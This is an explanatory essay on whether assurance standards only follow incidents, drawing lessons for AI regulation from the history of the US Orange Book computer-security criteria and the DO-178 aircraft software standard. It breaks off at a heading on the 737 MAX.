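# Do technology assurance standards only arrive after incidents, and what that means for AI

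## What assurance standards are, and how to tell whether an incident produced one

An assurance standard is a published set of requirements for checking that a product, process or organisation is safe or secure. Such standards exist for aircraft software, payment cards, cloud services and, more recently, artificial intelligence. They are meant to give people justified confidence that a system or organisation meets stated requirements, usually because someone other than its maker has checked. An airline passenger cannot inspect the code that flies the aircraft, so must rely on a third party to check it against a published standard.

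Organic milk in the United States shows how assurance works. The US Department of Agriculture publishes a standard, a set of rules on feed, pasture and medicines. In a yearly audit, an inspector visits the dairy and checks its barns and records against those rules. If the dairy passes, a third party called a certifier issues a certificate, which formally confirms that the farm meets the standard. Many certifiers are private bodies paid by the farmers they certify, so the department accredits them, which means it officially recognises them as competent. The mandate is the rule that makes compliance compulsory. Here it is a law that bars farms above a small sales threshold from selling milk as organic without a certificate. A contract or a purchasing rule can also serve as a mandate, as when a supermarket refuses to stock uncertified milk.

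A standard can exist before any law requires it. Farmers' associations wrote their own organic standards years before Congress legislated in 1990, and until then a farmer could often choose whether to follow them.

An attestation is a signed statement that a product or organisation meets the requirements. An independent auditor may sign it, or the supplier may, which is called self-attestation. Very small organic farms do roughly this when they sell on their own word, without a certificate. A management system standard covers how an organisation sets policy, assesses risk and corrects itself, but not how its product performs, so a dairy with an excellent procedure for investigating contaminated milk could still sell contaminated milk.

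### The belief, strong and weak

Drug approval and aviation safety are the usual examples of rules that came after people died. Carpenter and Sin (2007) observed in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* that scholars of regulation commonly say new statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. In the standard story, a dramatic event exposes the dangers of an unregulated market, the public is outraged, and elected officials respond. Lupo (2023) applies this story to AI in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*. He calls the history of high-tech regulation "a path studded with incidents" and thinks it plausible that AI will follow the same pattern.

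He argues, plausibly, that complex technologies have weak points nobody can find in advance and that trade secrecy hides others, so an accident may be the first chance outsiders have to see how a technology works. On this view, rule-makers wait for incidents because they do not know what rules to write until then.

The strong form of the belief is that no standard appears without a prior incident. The weak form is that experts may write a standard early, but it gains force through a law, contract or purchasing rule only after something goes wrong. A single standard written before any harm refutes the strong form, but only mandates that arrived without a prior incident refute the weak one. The difference matters where the first serious incident might be a catastrophe. If the weak form is true, early drafting is worthwhile because a standard will be ready to put into force after the incident,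 whereas under the strong form none would exist yet.

### Three dates and three questions

Testing whether assurance standards only arrive after incidents requires at least three dates for each standard: when the text was completed, when it became mandatory, and when it was later revised. Most accounts give only one. A committee can finish a text years before anyone has to follow it, and an incident that played no part in the drafting can still lead to the mandate or a stricter second edition. The same questions apply to each date: whether drafting had begun before the incident, whether the drafters cite the incident, and whether the change would probably have come anyway at about the same time.

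The date when drafting began is the most solid evidence of whether an incident produced a standard, because drafting leaves dated documents. The primary sources that Carpenter and Sin list include Senate hearings on a food and drug bill from December 1933, nearly four years before a poisonous medicine killed about a hundred people in the autumn of 1937. Popular histories credit the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 to those deaths. The deaths may well explain why Congress finally passed a bill, but they cannot explain why it was already considering one in 1933.

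Drafters' references to an incident are weaker evidence, because advocates have good reason to attach their proposals to a recent disaster. The political scientist Thomas Birkland (2019) points out in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that they will often argue the event would not have happened, or would have done less harm, had their proposal been in force. A clause that addresses a specific failure in the incident, in a draft from the months after it, is therefore better evidence than a mention in a preamble or press release, which proves little.

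Whether the change would have come anyway is a judgement, and the best evidence for it is the trend before the incident. Birkland cites Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who found that the closed circle of officials and legislators promoting American nuclear power had broken up by 1974, and that the prospects of civilian nuclear power had gone with it. That was about five years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a partial meltdown at a Pennsylvania reactor, which many people believe caused the industry's collapse. The accident may have hastened the decline, but it came too late to have started it.

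The answers determine whether a text, mandate or revision is reactive, anticipatory or neither. It is reactive if it would not have come when it did without a particular incident or run of losses. It is anticipatory if people adopted it because they expected a harm that had not yet occurred in that technology. An example of neither is a standard that a committee writes simply because every customer sends suppliers a different questionnaire. A single regime can have an anticipatory text and a reactive mandate, which is the pattern the weak form predicts.

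### Why the belief is easy to confirm

AI incidents are so frequent that one precedes almost any AI standard. Lupo examined three public databases of AI incidents, using a broad definition that includes cases where an AI system caused harm or nearly did. One of them, the AIAAIC repository, gathered 871 cases between 2019 and 2022, an average of at least four a week. Any AI standard published in those years therefore came within days of some logged incident. The fact that an incident came first is almost no evidence that it led to the standard. Anyone claiming that it did has to name the particular incident and show how it reached the people who drafted the standard.

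The other trap is selection bias, because histories tend to start with famous disasters and trace the rules that followed. *Navigating AI Compliance* (Tkeshelashvili and Saade, 2024), written for a US think tank, drew lessons for AI from eleven failures in other industries, including the collapse of Lehman Brothers, the Theranos fraud and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Choosing cases this way is sensible for studying how compliance breaks down, but it would be a poor way to study where rules come from, because every case is chosen for its disaster.

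Cases outside the usual histories are easy to find. In *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) cite the Acid Rain Program, part of the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act, as a regulatory change with no crisis before it. They suggest that American mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy are perhaps examples of crises with no significant change after them. Whether Katrina qualifies depends on what counts as "significant", because Congress passed a reform act in 2006 that returned preparedness work to the federal disaster agency.

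The strong form of the claim is that a standard cannot arise without an incident, so a fair test starts from standards and looks back for incidents. The test here covers seven regimes: the US defence department's criteria for secure computers, and the rules for aircraft software, medical device software, companies that process other firms' data, payment cards, government cloud services and software sold to US agencies. To bring the test up to the present, it also covers ISO/IEC 42001, an international management system standard for AI, and the newer rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models and systems at a given time). A single standard or set of rules written before any relevant incident would be enough to disprove the strong form. However, the sample leaves out incidents that produced no standard, so it can't be used to estimate how often an incident produces one.

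Hindsight makes both traps worse. Bennear (2017), in *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret*, uses the term "policy regret" for the conviction, after a crisis, that officials should have known about the gaps in their rules and closed them. After Katrina, a bipartisan inquiry found that engineers had designed the New Orleans levees for "standard" hurricanes, not the most severe storms. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, another found the inspections and regulations insufficient. Such regret tends to come with a desire for reform. It also affects how people later explain the new rule. Because the gap looks obvious afterwards, the rule looks like a direct response to the disaster, even where a draft had been circulating for years.

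### Which events move an agenda

A focusing event is a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that puts a problem on the political agenda. The idea comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who built his account in the 1980s from interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He argued that problems, proposals and political moods develop largely independently, and that policy changes when the three come together in a short "window of opportunity". A disaster can open the window, but policy change also requires what Kingdon called an accompaniment, an idea already in circulation that someone can attach to the disaster.

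Birkland made the concept of focusing events measurable. He narrowed it to events with a definite time and place, and called them "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw. For his 1997 book *After Disaster*, he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He recorded deaths, property damage and the number of people affected, then measured how much the agenda grew around each event. News coverage and the extent of the damage were associated with greater attention to the problem, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, a profile of his research, but the internal politics of each field also made a large difference.

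In lecture slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare, Birkland compared what witnesses told Congress about hurricanes and earthquakes. Hurricane witnesses talked mainly about disaster relief, whether or not they were discussing a specific storm. Earthquake witnesses talked about relief when they discussed a specific earthquake, but otherwise about the national programme for reducing earthquake hazards. Birkland's explanation is that the earthquake field has more politics and that ideas matter more in it.

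The oil and nuclear industries also responded differently to their accidents. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, environmental groups went to Congress more often and named particular spills, while oil companies stayed away or spoke of spills in general. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry came forward. The accident had done no visible damage and, by all accounts, killed nobody, so nuclear companies could present it as proof that their layers of back-up systems worked. Birkland now thinks his early theory was too mechanical on this point. He had assumed that the causes of a disaster become clear once it happens, but in practice people often fight over what it meant.

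Ready-made proposals do well in that contest because the window for action is short. The Exxon Valdez spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, long before the official commission reported on what had gone wrong, and many if not most of its provisions had been on conservative wish lists for years. When Birkland traced the ideas in aviation security law across successive incidents, he found that September 11 had produced little that was new to specialists but had given them an occasion to gather up their existing proposals. This suggests that a small expert community writes the text of a standard first, and an incident then provides the mandate for it. That is a reason to expect the weak form to do better than the strong one, though a pattern in American legislation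 may not hold for technical committees.

*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reports earlier research in which policy windows opened through accumulated experience with a problem and tended to stay shut after one-off events. Its own study used regression to estimate how quarterly counts of human cases of COVID-19, Ebola, SARS and two kinds of influenza affected mentions in the New York Times and entries in the Congressional Record from 1995 to 2020. COVID-19 had a profound effect on both, but the paper concludes that it does not fit the classic definition of a focusing event, because it built up over months, experts had expected it, and it was not confined to one place. Losses from card fraud and software vulnerabilities also often build up gradually, as in an epidemic, rather than arriving all at once, as in an oil spill, so the definition of "reactive" has to include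 a run of losses as well as a single shock.

A new rule also doesn't prove that anyone learned from the event. DeLeo and colleagues warn that many post-disaster laws only send more money to existing programmes. Birkland found that state and local governments rarely learn from disasters, and he calls many "lessons learned" reports "fantasy documents" because people write them in haste and for political ends. In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, he gives the example of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which was moved into the new Department of Homeland Security after September 11. He argues that the emergency response in New York and at the Pentagon had gone reasonably well and gave no grounds for the move, which then weakened the country's ability to deal with natural disasters. The move was a reaction to the attacks, but it addressed a problem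 that they had not revealed.

### From cosmetic change to new institutions

The largest comparative study of the question is *Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener of Duke University. Its ten historical case studies cover offshore oil, nuclear power and finance, with responses from the United States, Europe and Japan. Balleisen and colleagues say they chose cases in which some regulatory change typically followed a crisis, because they took it as given that this sometimes happens and wanted to know how. The book is therefore good evidence of how crises lead to regulatory change, but it can't show how often they do.

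Government responses in the ten cases ranged from cosmetic changes that covered for inaction to stronger incentives, more required disclosure, tighter technical standards and reorganised agencies. Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, a conference talk from the same project, listed what separates significant change from cosmetic change. The top factor is how much governments had already invested in reforms that opponents had blocked, which fits Birkland's finding about ready-made proposals. The list also includes the severity of the harm, identifiable villains and victims, a persuasive story about what happened, a pattern of repeated crises, and proximity, by which he meant whether people see the disaster as one that could happen to them. A regulator can dismiss a foreign accident if the technology or institutions involved look different enough from its own.

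The American response to Deepwater Horizon shows how a large reorganisation can miss its target. After the blowout killed eleven workers, the government broke up the Minerals Management Service, which both regulated offshore drilling and collected the revenue from it. Reformers hoped to sharpen the regulator's focus, as they did after the financial crisis and the Fukushima meltdown, according to *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012). But the widely reported misconduct, including gifts from companies and sexual relationships with their staff, occurred largely in the revenue office. Carrigan argued that this office was separate from the regulatory ones in both location and function, in remarks reported in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011). In *Reform in Real Time*, his chapter for the Duke volume, he warns that an outwardly dramatic response can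 be "merely symbolic". Balleisen was less sure and put a question mark beside "limited/cosmetic" in his notes on the case.

The editors' main practical proposal is a standing body of investigators, modeled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, to establish causes before a political consensus forms about them. Balleisen found that regulatory change after a crisis often takes a decade or more, because both the causes and the remedies are complicated. This lag makes it hard to trace a standard to its origin. A search that stops two years after an incident will miss real effects, while a ten-year search will include dozens of other incidents whose timing fits equally well, so researchers have to use the drafting record to decide which incidents led to the standard.

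## The Orange Book: US defence criteria for secure computers

In August 1983 the US Department of Defense published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, a standard for rating how well a computer protects classified information. It soon became known as the Orange Book, after the colour of its cover. Its drafting record is unusually full and goes back to 1967, so it is possible to check whether a breach started the work.

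### A problem the military saw coming

Until the mid-1960s most computers ran one job at a time, so an agency could lock the machine in a vault and run classified jobs separately from the rest. Time-sharing let many people use one machine at once, from terminals that might be in different buildings, with their programs and data in the same memory. Only the operating system now kept users apart, and its designers had planned for accidents, not for a user deliberately trying to read someone else's files.

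Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) told a computer conference in the spring of 1967 that users' programs "must be considered to be hostile". He pointed out that some products on the market stopped one program from overwriting another's memory but not from reading it (MacKenzie and Pottinger, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, 1997). That year a large defence contractor proposed selling outside customers time on a mainframe it was using for a classified aircraft project, and the Department of Defense realised it had no policy for this.

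In October 1967 the Department of Defense set up a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), lists three reasons for the study: the government was buying more shared systems, contractors and military operators were worried about securing them, and a group of security administrators had submitted a paper asking for action. None of these reasons was a break-in. The task force concluded that existing technology could protect a closed system, where every user had a security clearance and every terminal was guarded, but not an open one with uncleared users on ordinary communication lines. It also recommended creating a technical body to certify systems.

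This was a problem for the Air Force, whose airlift command wanted to plan occasional secret missions on the same mainframe that uncleared staff used for routine cargo and passengers. In 1972 the Air Force commissioned a second panel, led by the consultant James Anderson, to find solutions.

The Anderson panel is best known for estimating that the lack of secure systems cost the Air Force $100 million a year. The figure, from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), covers the cost of working around the problem, not losses from break-ins. Commands bought separate computers for separate applications, ran classified work at night with the terminals disconnected, and cleared every user for the most secret file on the machine. The panel thought such measures added about 40% to the cost of an average system. The Air Force was spending about $347 million a year on its computers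 and the people who ran them, of which a 40% mark-up accounts for $99 million. The estimate is rough, but it means the economic case for secure computers rested on money the Air Force was already spending. The harm from an enemy break-in was still a forecast. Anderson warned of a possible "big catastrophe" that could provoke armed conflict, but conceded there was no evidence so far that anyone had maliciously planted a hidden way into commercial system software.

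### From the reference monitor to published criteria

The panel's main technical idea was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks the request against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson showed how a Honeywell operating system of the time fell short. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but that check was off while most of the operating system ran, including when it was acting for a user. The operating system also had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to examine. Roger Schell, the Air Force major who had commissioned the study, wanted to put the monitor in a small "security kernel" at the core of the system. An early demonstration kernel had about 1,000 instructions.

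David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, of the research corporation MITRE, then worked out what rules a monitor should enforce. Users may not read anything above their clearance. A program that is reading a secret file may not write to a less secret one. Otherwise, a hostile program hidden inside a useful one could copy secrets to where an uncleared user can read them. These controls are called mandatory because users cannot waive them. Under discretionary controls, the owner of a file decides who sees it.

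The Air Force never fully funded the research plan, and its main project collapsed in 1976. Steven Lipner writes in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that some senior officials believed industry would solve any problem worth solving. Steve Walker, a Pentagon official, then changed the strategy. The Defense Department would publish criteria and rate the products that computer companies were selling anyway, rather than have contractors build special secure systems for the government.

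Grace Nibaldi of MITRE drafted the first version of the criteria in October 1979, with seven levels numbered from 0 to 6. The top level required verified hardware, which she said was beyond anything expected in the 1980s. In 1981 the Department of Defense set up an evaluation centre inside the NSA, and in May 1982 the centre released a public draft, promising the final text by October. Marvin Schaefer, the centre's chief scientist, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the comments filled file drawers. The final text did not appear until August 1983. According to the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991), the department adopted a revised version as a military standard in December 1985, which made it a requirement for defence systems.

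### What the evaluators checked

The Orange Book put systems into seven classes, each including the requirements of the class below it. The counts here come from Lipner and include repeat evaluations of new versions of the same product.

| Class | Name | What it added | Evaluations, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | Nothing; for systems that failed to reach a higher class | not counted |
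| C1 | Discretionary security protection | Users can keep others out of their files | 1 |
| C2 | Controlled access protection | Individual logins and a record of security-relevant actions | 32 |
| B1 | Labeled security protection | Secrecy labels on data, with mandatory controls | 28 |
| B2 | Structured protection | A formal security model, and mandatory controls over the whole system | 6 |
| B3 | Security domains | A full reference monitor, simple enough to analyse | 5 |
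| A1 | Verified design | The functions of B3, plus mathematical verification of the design | 4 |

At C2, evaluators checked ordinary security features against the manuals, the vendor's test records and a short description of the design. One requirement was that a new file must not contain data left over from a deleted one. An early draft had named IBM's security package RACF as an example of C2, but RACF fell short of even this level and received only a C1 in 1984. Lipner remembers the problem as leftover data, while Schaefer says IBM's customers wanted to be able to switch off the audit record; in both accounts, the motive was speed.

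At A1 the vendor had to express its security policy as a mathematical model, write a formal specification of the system's design, and use an approved verification tool to show that the design was consistent with the model. The vendor also had to search for covert channels, which are ways of passing information that the model does not cover. For example, a program with top-secret access can open and close an unclassified file that an uncleared program is trying to edit. The uncleared program can detect when the file is locked, so it receives a message one bit at a time.

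Evaluators did not require proof that the finished code matched the verified design. Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, two specialists in automated proof, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof" in 1985. Others defended the omission, arguing that correct code is no help if the design is wrong. Another reason was the time such proofs took. On one early project, highly trained specialists verified two to six lines of code per working day. At that pace, the almost 50,000 executable statements in Digital Equipment's security kernel for its VAX computers would have taken 33 to 100 person-years.

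### Break-ins by invitation

Penetration tests, in which a team tries to break into a system with permission, supplied much of the evidence that incidents supply in other fields. An Air Force team that included Schell and Lipner broke into Multics, a time-sharing system. Its designers had made security a goal, so the break-in was harder to dismiss than one into an ordinary product. Anderson reported that no known team had failed to break in. His panel estimated that someone who knew the system could break into virtually any current product with a month's work and less than $3,000, or about $8,000 if the maker had first repaired every known flaw. The makers and users of one large system had recently spent 10 to 15 person-years on such repairs.

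A penetration test can expose a weakness before an enemy uses it, but the result is informative only if the testers get in. If they fail, the system may be secure, or they may have lacked skill or imagination. Schaefer says that, within a couple of weeks, a new team could generally get into a system that had passed an earlier test. This is why Anderson and Schell wanted a design that evaluators could analyse, rather than a long record of failed attacks.

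The tests were less effective at winning funding. Schaefer says openly that researchers used them to create demand for their own field, because the military was reluctant to fund work without a validated requirement. Some clients did not believe the results until they watched a remote user take over their machine, and others decided that nobody would really do such a thing. The hoped-for "golden age" of funding never came. The tests did give researchers worked examples of which designs resisted attack, and so contributed more to the content of the standard than to its political support.

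No real breach appears to have driven the work. There were some early intrusions, but Schaefer's own examples are of researchers, including himself, tampering with a shared machine in the 1960s to get their jobs done faster. The best evidence is that during the struggle to make the criteria a military standard, between 1983 and 1985, more than one agency wanted them to be optional, arguing that there was "no validated computer security threat". This would have been an odd objection if a known breach had prompted the project. Some records are still classified, so a secret incident remains possible, but these agencies would have to have either not known about it or not taken it seriously.

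The text was therefore anticipatory, which refutes the strong form of the belief that standards only follow incidents. The mandates count against the weak form too. The centre sought the 1985 standard so that procurement officers could rely on its list of rated products. A second mandate, issued in 1987 under the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies to use C2 systems for national security information, to create demand for rated products. Neither Lipner nor Schaefer connects these decisions with a breach. However, a government can impose a purchasing rule on itself more easily than it can regulate an industry, and agencies did not always apply this one strictly. One developer told MacKenzie and Pottinger that agencies would ask for strong security in their tenders and then waive the requirement or weaken it.

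### Slow evaluations and few buyers

The Orange Book assumed that vendors would start at C2 and move up to higher ratings. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP, had reached B2 or above. Of the 76 evaluations that Lipner counts up to 1998, 60 were at C2 or B1. The busiest year was 1994, with 17 evaluations, two years after the slogan's 1992 deadline.

Evaluation was slow partly because the text was ambiguous. The people who wrote it had worked together for years and thought they agreed on what terms such as "named objects" meant, but when evaluators asked them, they often gave different answers. The centre began issuing formal interpretations, which could take weeks to years and tended to add requirements. Schaefer calls this growth in requirements "criteria creep". Evaluators also insisted on detailed design documents even for C2 products, and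 vendors hired people to write documents that their own engineers did not use.

Delays were worse at the highest rating, A1. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a defence network, received its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation. Digital Equipment conceived its VAX kernel in 1981 and had a prototype running by 1984, but full field testing began only in late 1989. By then the hardware was near the end of its life, the product did not support Ethernet networking, and many customers had moved from shared machines to workstations. The company cancelled it in 1990. Lipner, the manager responsible, judged that it would never make money, and export controls had further reduced the market. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which small sales raised the price of secure products, and high prices and old technology kept sales small.

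Vendors had reason to expect a market. As Anderson noted in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), IBM had announced that it would spend $40 million on computer security over five years. But the Bell–LaPadula rules came from the military's system of clearances, which few businesses had. Banks worried more about someone altering a record than reading it. The rules were awkward even for the military. A trial by the Naval Research Laboratory found that a message system built on them was almost unusable. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP, and its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3.

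The criteria also led to some absurd procurement decisions. When the Air Force asked for a B2 system, a procurement officer refused the request as anticompetitive because only Multics qualified. At least one other buyer demanded an A2 product, a class that existed only in the drafts, so that its purchase would not become obsolete.

Lipner and Schaefer agree on most of these facts but not on what went wrong. Lipner concludes that the harm outweighed the good. He thinks the government was too small a customer to change how vendors built products, and that the criteria led researchers into "blind alleys" such as mandatory controls. He grants that the C2 features are now common, but doubts whether vendors needed the Orange Book to add them. Schaefer thinks the fixed classes were right and blames the execution, citing vague wording, a shortage of experienced evaluators, and a cautious process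 that drove vendors away.

Both men have something to defend, since Schaefer helped write the criteria and Lipner cancelled a product meant to meet them. On the higher classes, Lipner's argument is stronger. Faster evaluation would have made the products more current, but it would not have given businesses a use for military secrecy labels. Schaefer's own evidence supports this, as he admits that he could not persuade the centre's director, or most of its office chiefs, to use any product on its approved list. His complaints about process are more convincing at C2, where customers did want the features and the centre was largely responsible for the delays. Because it was written early, the Orange Book based its requirements on the shared mainframe just before personal computers and networks displaced it, and early AI standards face the same danger.

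### What the Common Criteria kept

European governments wrote their own criteria in response, partly because the American centre evaluated only American vendors' products. Companies selling in both markets then needed two evaluations. At the end of the 1990s an international standard, the Common Criteria, replaced both systems. It kept the Orange Book's central idea, that governments should oversee the evaluation of commercial products against published requirements, but dropped the single ranking of classes.

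Schell had fought for those ranked classes because procurement officers knew how to specify a purchase but not how to compare security designs. But a higher class always required both more features and stronger evidence that they worked, so no class suited a simple device with very strong evidence. The Common Criteria separate features from evidence, and let governments or buyers combine requirements into a "protection profile" for a type of product. Schaefer considers the result bloated and confusing, with too many slightly different profiles for a customer to compare.

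The Common Criteria also inherited the heavy documentation and the stream of interpretations. From the late 1990s, independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software, and it became clear that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. This is strong evidence that the paperwork did not make products more secure, but weaker evidence against B3 or A1 designs, because hardly anyone was selling them. The participating governments eventually moved to narrower requirements with specific tests. In 2014 the American scheme stated that broad evaluation of operating systems, the Orange Book's original purpose, did not improve security enough to justify its cost.

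## DO-178: rules for aircraft software

The aviation software standard DO-178, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, came out in January 1982, nineteen months before the Orange Book. It was meant to help the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve the design of every American airliner, decide whether the software on board was fit to fly. Aviation still uses a revised edition of DO-178.

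### Written for a new technology

According to *Software Specs* (Watrous, 2005), software first flew on aircraft in the 1970s, and by the end of the decade regulators needed guidance on it that industry would accept. In 2005 Watrous was president of RTCA, an association of American aviation companies and government bodies that settles technical questions by consensus. RTCA set up a committee on "Digital Avionics Software" in May 1980 (avionics are an aircraft's electronic systems). RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, had started earlier and had its own text ready by October, but held it back so that the two organizations could agree on a common one.

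This history comes from an appendix to the third edition, RTCA's *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (1992), which mentions no accident. A European group had taken up the same problem separately at about the same time, which also suggests that the technology itself prompted the standard. The best evidence that no crash prompted it is that, as late as 2011, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error.

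The FAA recognised DO-178 in September 1982 in *Advisory Circular 20-115*, explaining that it expected future avionics to use microcomputers extensively. Manufacturers could use the standard as "a means, but not the only means" of getting their software approved. In practice this was a mandate, because the law already required approval and a company that ignored DO-178 had to persuade the FAA in some other way. Both the text and the mandate were therefore anticipatory, which counts against the weak form of the belief as well as the strong one.

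In his slides *Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, Boeing engineer Elliott (2011) describes the first edition of DO-178 as a set of best practices. It sorted software into three tiers (critical, essential and non-essential) but gave no specific objectives. A new committee began revising it in 1983 to reflect experience certifying aircraft, and finished DO-178A in 1985. That edition was more rigorous, but many companies new to avionics did not know how to satisfy it. Elliott says entire projects failed because applicants and authorities were at cross purposes.

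In 1989 the FAA asked for another revision. RTCA cited rapid advances in software and conflicting interpretations of the text, and the committee's eleven-point brief included programming tools and off-the-shelf software. DO-178B, a complete rewrite, was published in December 1992. DO-178C followed in December 2011, about three years late, with supplements on newer techniques, including formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software. The drafters wanted to modernise the standard "without raising the bar", according to *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012), because they thought the existing level of effort was about right. This suggests that they were not responding to a disaster.

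### Severity, levels and objectives

The manufacturer analyses the aircraft's functions before its software. For each function, such as managing fuel, engineers ask what would happen if it stopped, worked incorrectly or acted when it should not. They rank these failure conditions by severity. More severe conditions must be rarer, and no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition. The worst condition the software could cause determines its level.

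The tolerable rates and numbers of objectives below come from *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) by Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International. The examples come from Elliott.

| Level | Failure condition | Example | Tolerable rate per flight-hour | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft cannot continue to fly and land safely | The fuel system fails to refill the wing tanks and the engines stop | 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) | 66 |
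| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or a crew too burdened to rely on | An airliner overruns the runway | 10⁻⁷ (one in 10 million) | 65 |
| C | Major: significant, but less serious than hazardous | Fire-suppressing gas fills the cabin when there is no fire | 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000) | 57 |
| D | Minor: noticeable | A database of navigation aids is unavailable and the crew changes route | – | 28 |
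| E | No effect on safety | An emergency beacon fails | – | none |

An objective is something the manufacturer must show, for example that each requirement can be traced to the code that implements it and to a test. At each level, some objectives must be met "with independence", meaning that someone other than the developers does the checking. DO-178B mostly lets the manufacturer choose how to meet the objectives.

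One of the exceptions is modified condition/decision coverage, a demanding form of testing at level A. Suppose the spoilers, wing panels that help an aircraft slow down, must deploy only when both main landing gear legs are carrying weight. Testers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, so they run the code with both legs loaded, then with only the left, and then with only the right. They derive the tests from the requirements but measure how much of the code the tests exercise, so any code that no requirement calls for shows up as unexercised.

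### Where one in a billion comes from

American regulations require catastrophic failure conditions to be "extremely improbable", which the FAA interprets as not expected during the entire life of all aircraft of one type. Rushby gives the usual way of turning this into a number. Take 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years:

100 × 3,000 × 33 ≈ 10 million flight-hours

Now suppose each aircraft has 10 systems, each with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, or 100 in all. If each condition occurs at a rate of *p* per hour, the expected number of catastrophic failures over the life of the fleet is:

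10,000,000 × 100 × *p* = 1,000,000,000 × *p*

To keep this below about one, *p* must be below about 10⁻⁹. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. At exactly 10⁻⁹, the expected number of catastrophic failures across the fleet would still be one, and some modern types have thousands of aircraft that fly more hours and stay in service longer. The same reasoning would now give a stricter target, but regulators have kept the old one as an aid to engineering judgement.

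European regulators also derive this figure from the accident record. The generation of airliners before software became common had about one serious accident per million flight-hours. System failures caused about 10% of these, or about one per 10 million hours. Dividing that rate among 100 failure conditions again gives 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour.

Nobody can confirm such a rate by testing. An international standard for industrial safety systems, cited in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), requires about 3 billion hours without failure for 95% confidence, which would take a single test machine about 340,000 years. Daniels and Tudor add that software does not wear out at random as a metal part does. A program that mishandles 29 February could run perfectly for 35,040 hours, from 1 March 2016 to 28 February 2020, and fail the next day.

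DO-178C states that developing software to a given level does not assign it a failure rate. Rushby calls this a conundrum, because the aircraft's targets are probabilities of failure but the objectives for software concern its correctness. The higher levels just require more evidence of correctness, and it isn't obvious why that should make failures a hundred times rarer.

Rushby's proposed answer is to ask how likely it is that the software is perfect, meaning that it would never cause a safety failure however long it ran. Perfect software cannot fail, so:

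P(failure) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(failure, if it is imperfect)

More checking raises confidence that the software is perfect, which lowers the chance of imperfection and so the chance of failure. Rushby doubted that level A software achieves 10⁻⁹, despite the absence of crashes, because several incidents had involved software with far fewer than a billion hours in service. He put the actual failure rate at perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. If testing of the complete aircraft keeps the chance that imperfect software fails below about 10⁻³, level A may reduce the chance of imperfection only to about 1 in 10,000. He admitted to cutting corners in this argument, but it shows that the safety record falls far short of proving that the target has been met.

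### A good record without an agreed explanation

The lack of crashes blamed on software is still remarkable, and Rushby also credited software with the largest recent improvement in aviation safety. Ground-warning systems had largely eliminated accidents in which disoriented pilots flew a sound aircraft into the ground. Such accidents had previously caused half of all aviation deaths.

He offered several explanations, only some of which concern DO-178B. Investigators examine every accident and incident, and later standards incorporate the lessons. Passenger aircraft are much alike and change slowly, so standards committees can keep up. The few companies that build aircraft systems have long experience and take safety seriously, and firms such as Boeing and Airbus watch their suppliers closely. He worried that manufacturers were weakening these protections by outsourcing software to companies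 without that tradition.

There is little data to separate these explanations. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) found no public evidence of how many defects remain at each level. Daniels cites one analysis of avionics code that found no significant difference in anomaly rates between levels A and B. He feared that if nobody knows why the standard works, someone trying to save money could drop the part that makes it work.

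Judging by the incidents, DO-178 is weak at catching bad requirements. In Rushby's reading, essentially all flight software failures came from bad requirements and none from programming errors. When an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, one contributing factor was a requirement like the one in the testing example above. The spoilers and reverse thrust would not deploy until both main landing gear legs registered the aircraft's weight, which delayed the braking. Code that implements such a rule perfectly will pass every test derived from it. The claim that software had caused no crashes therefore depended on not counting dangerous requirements as software errors.

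### The 737 MAX

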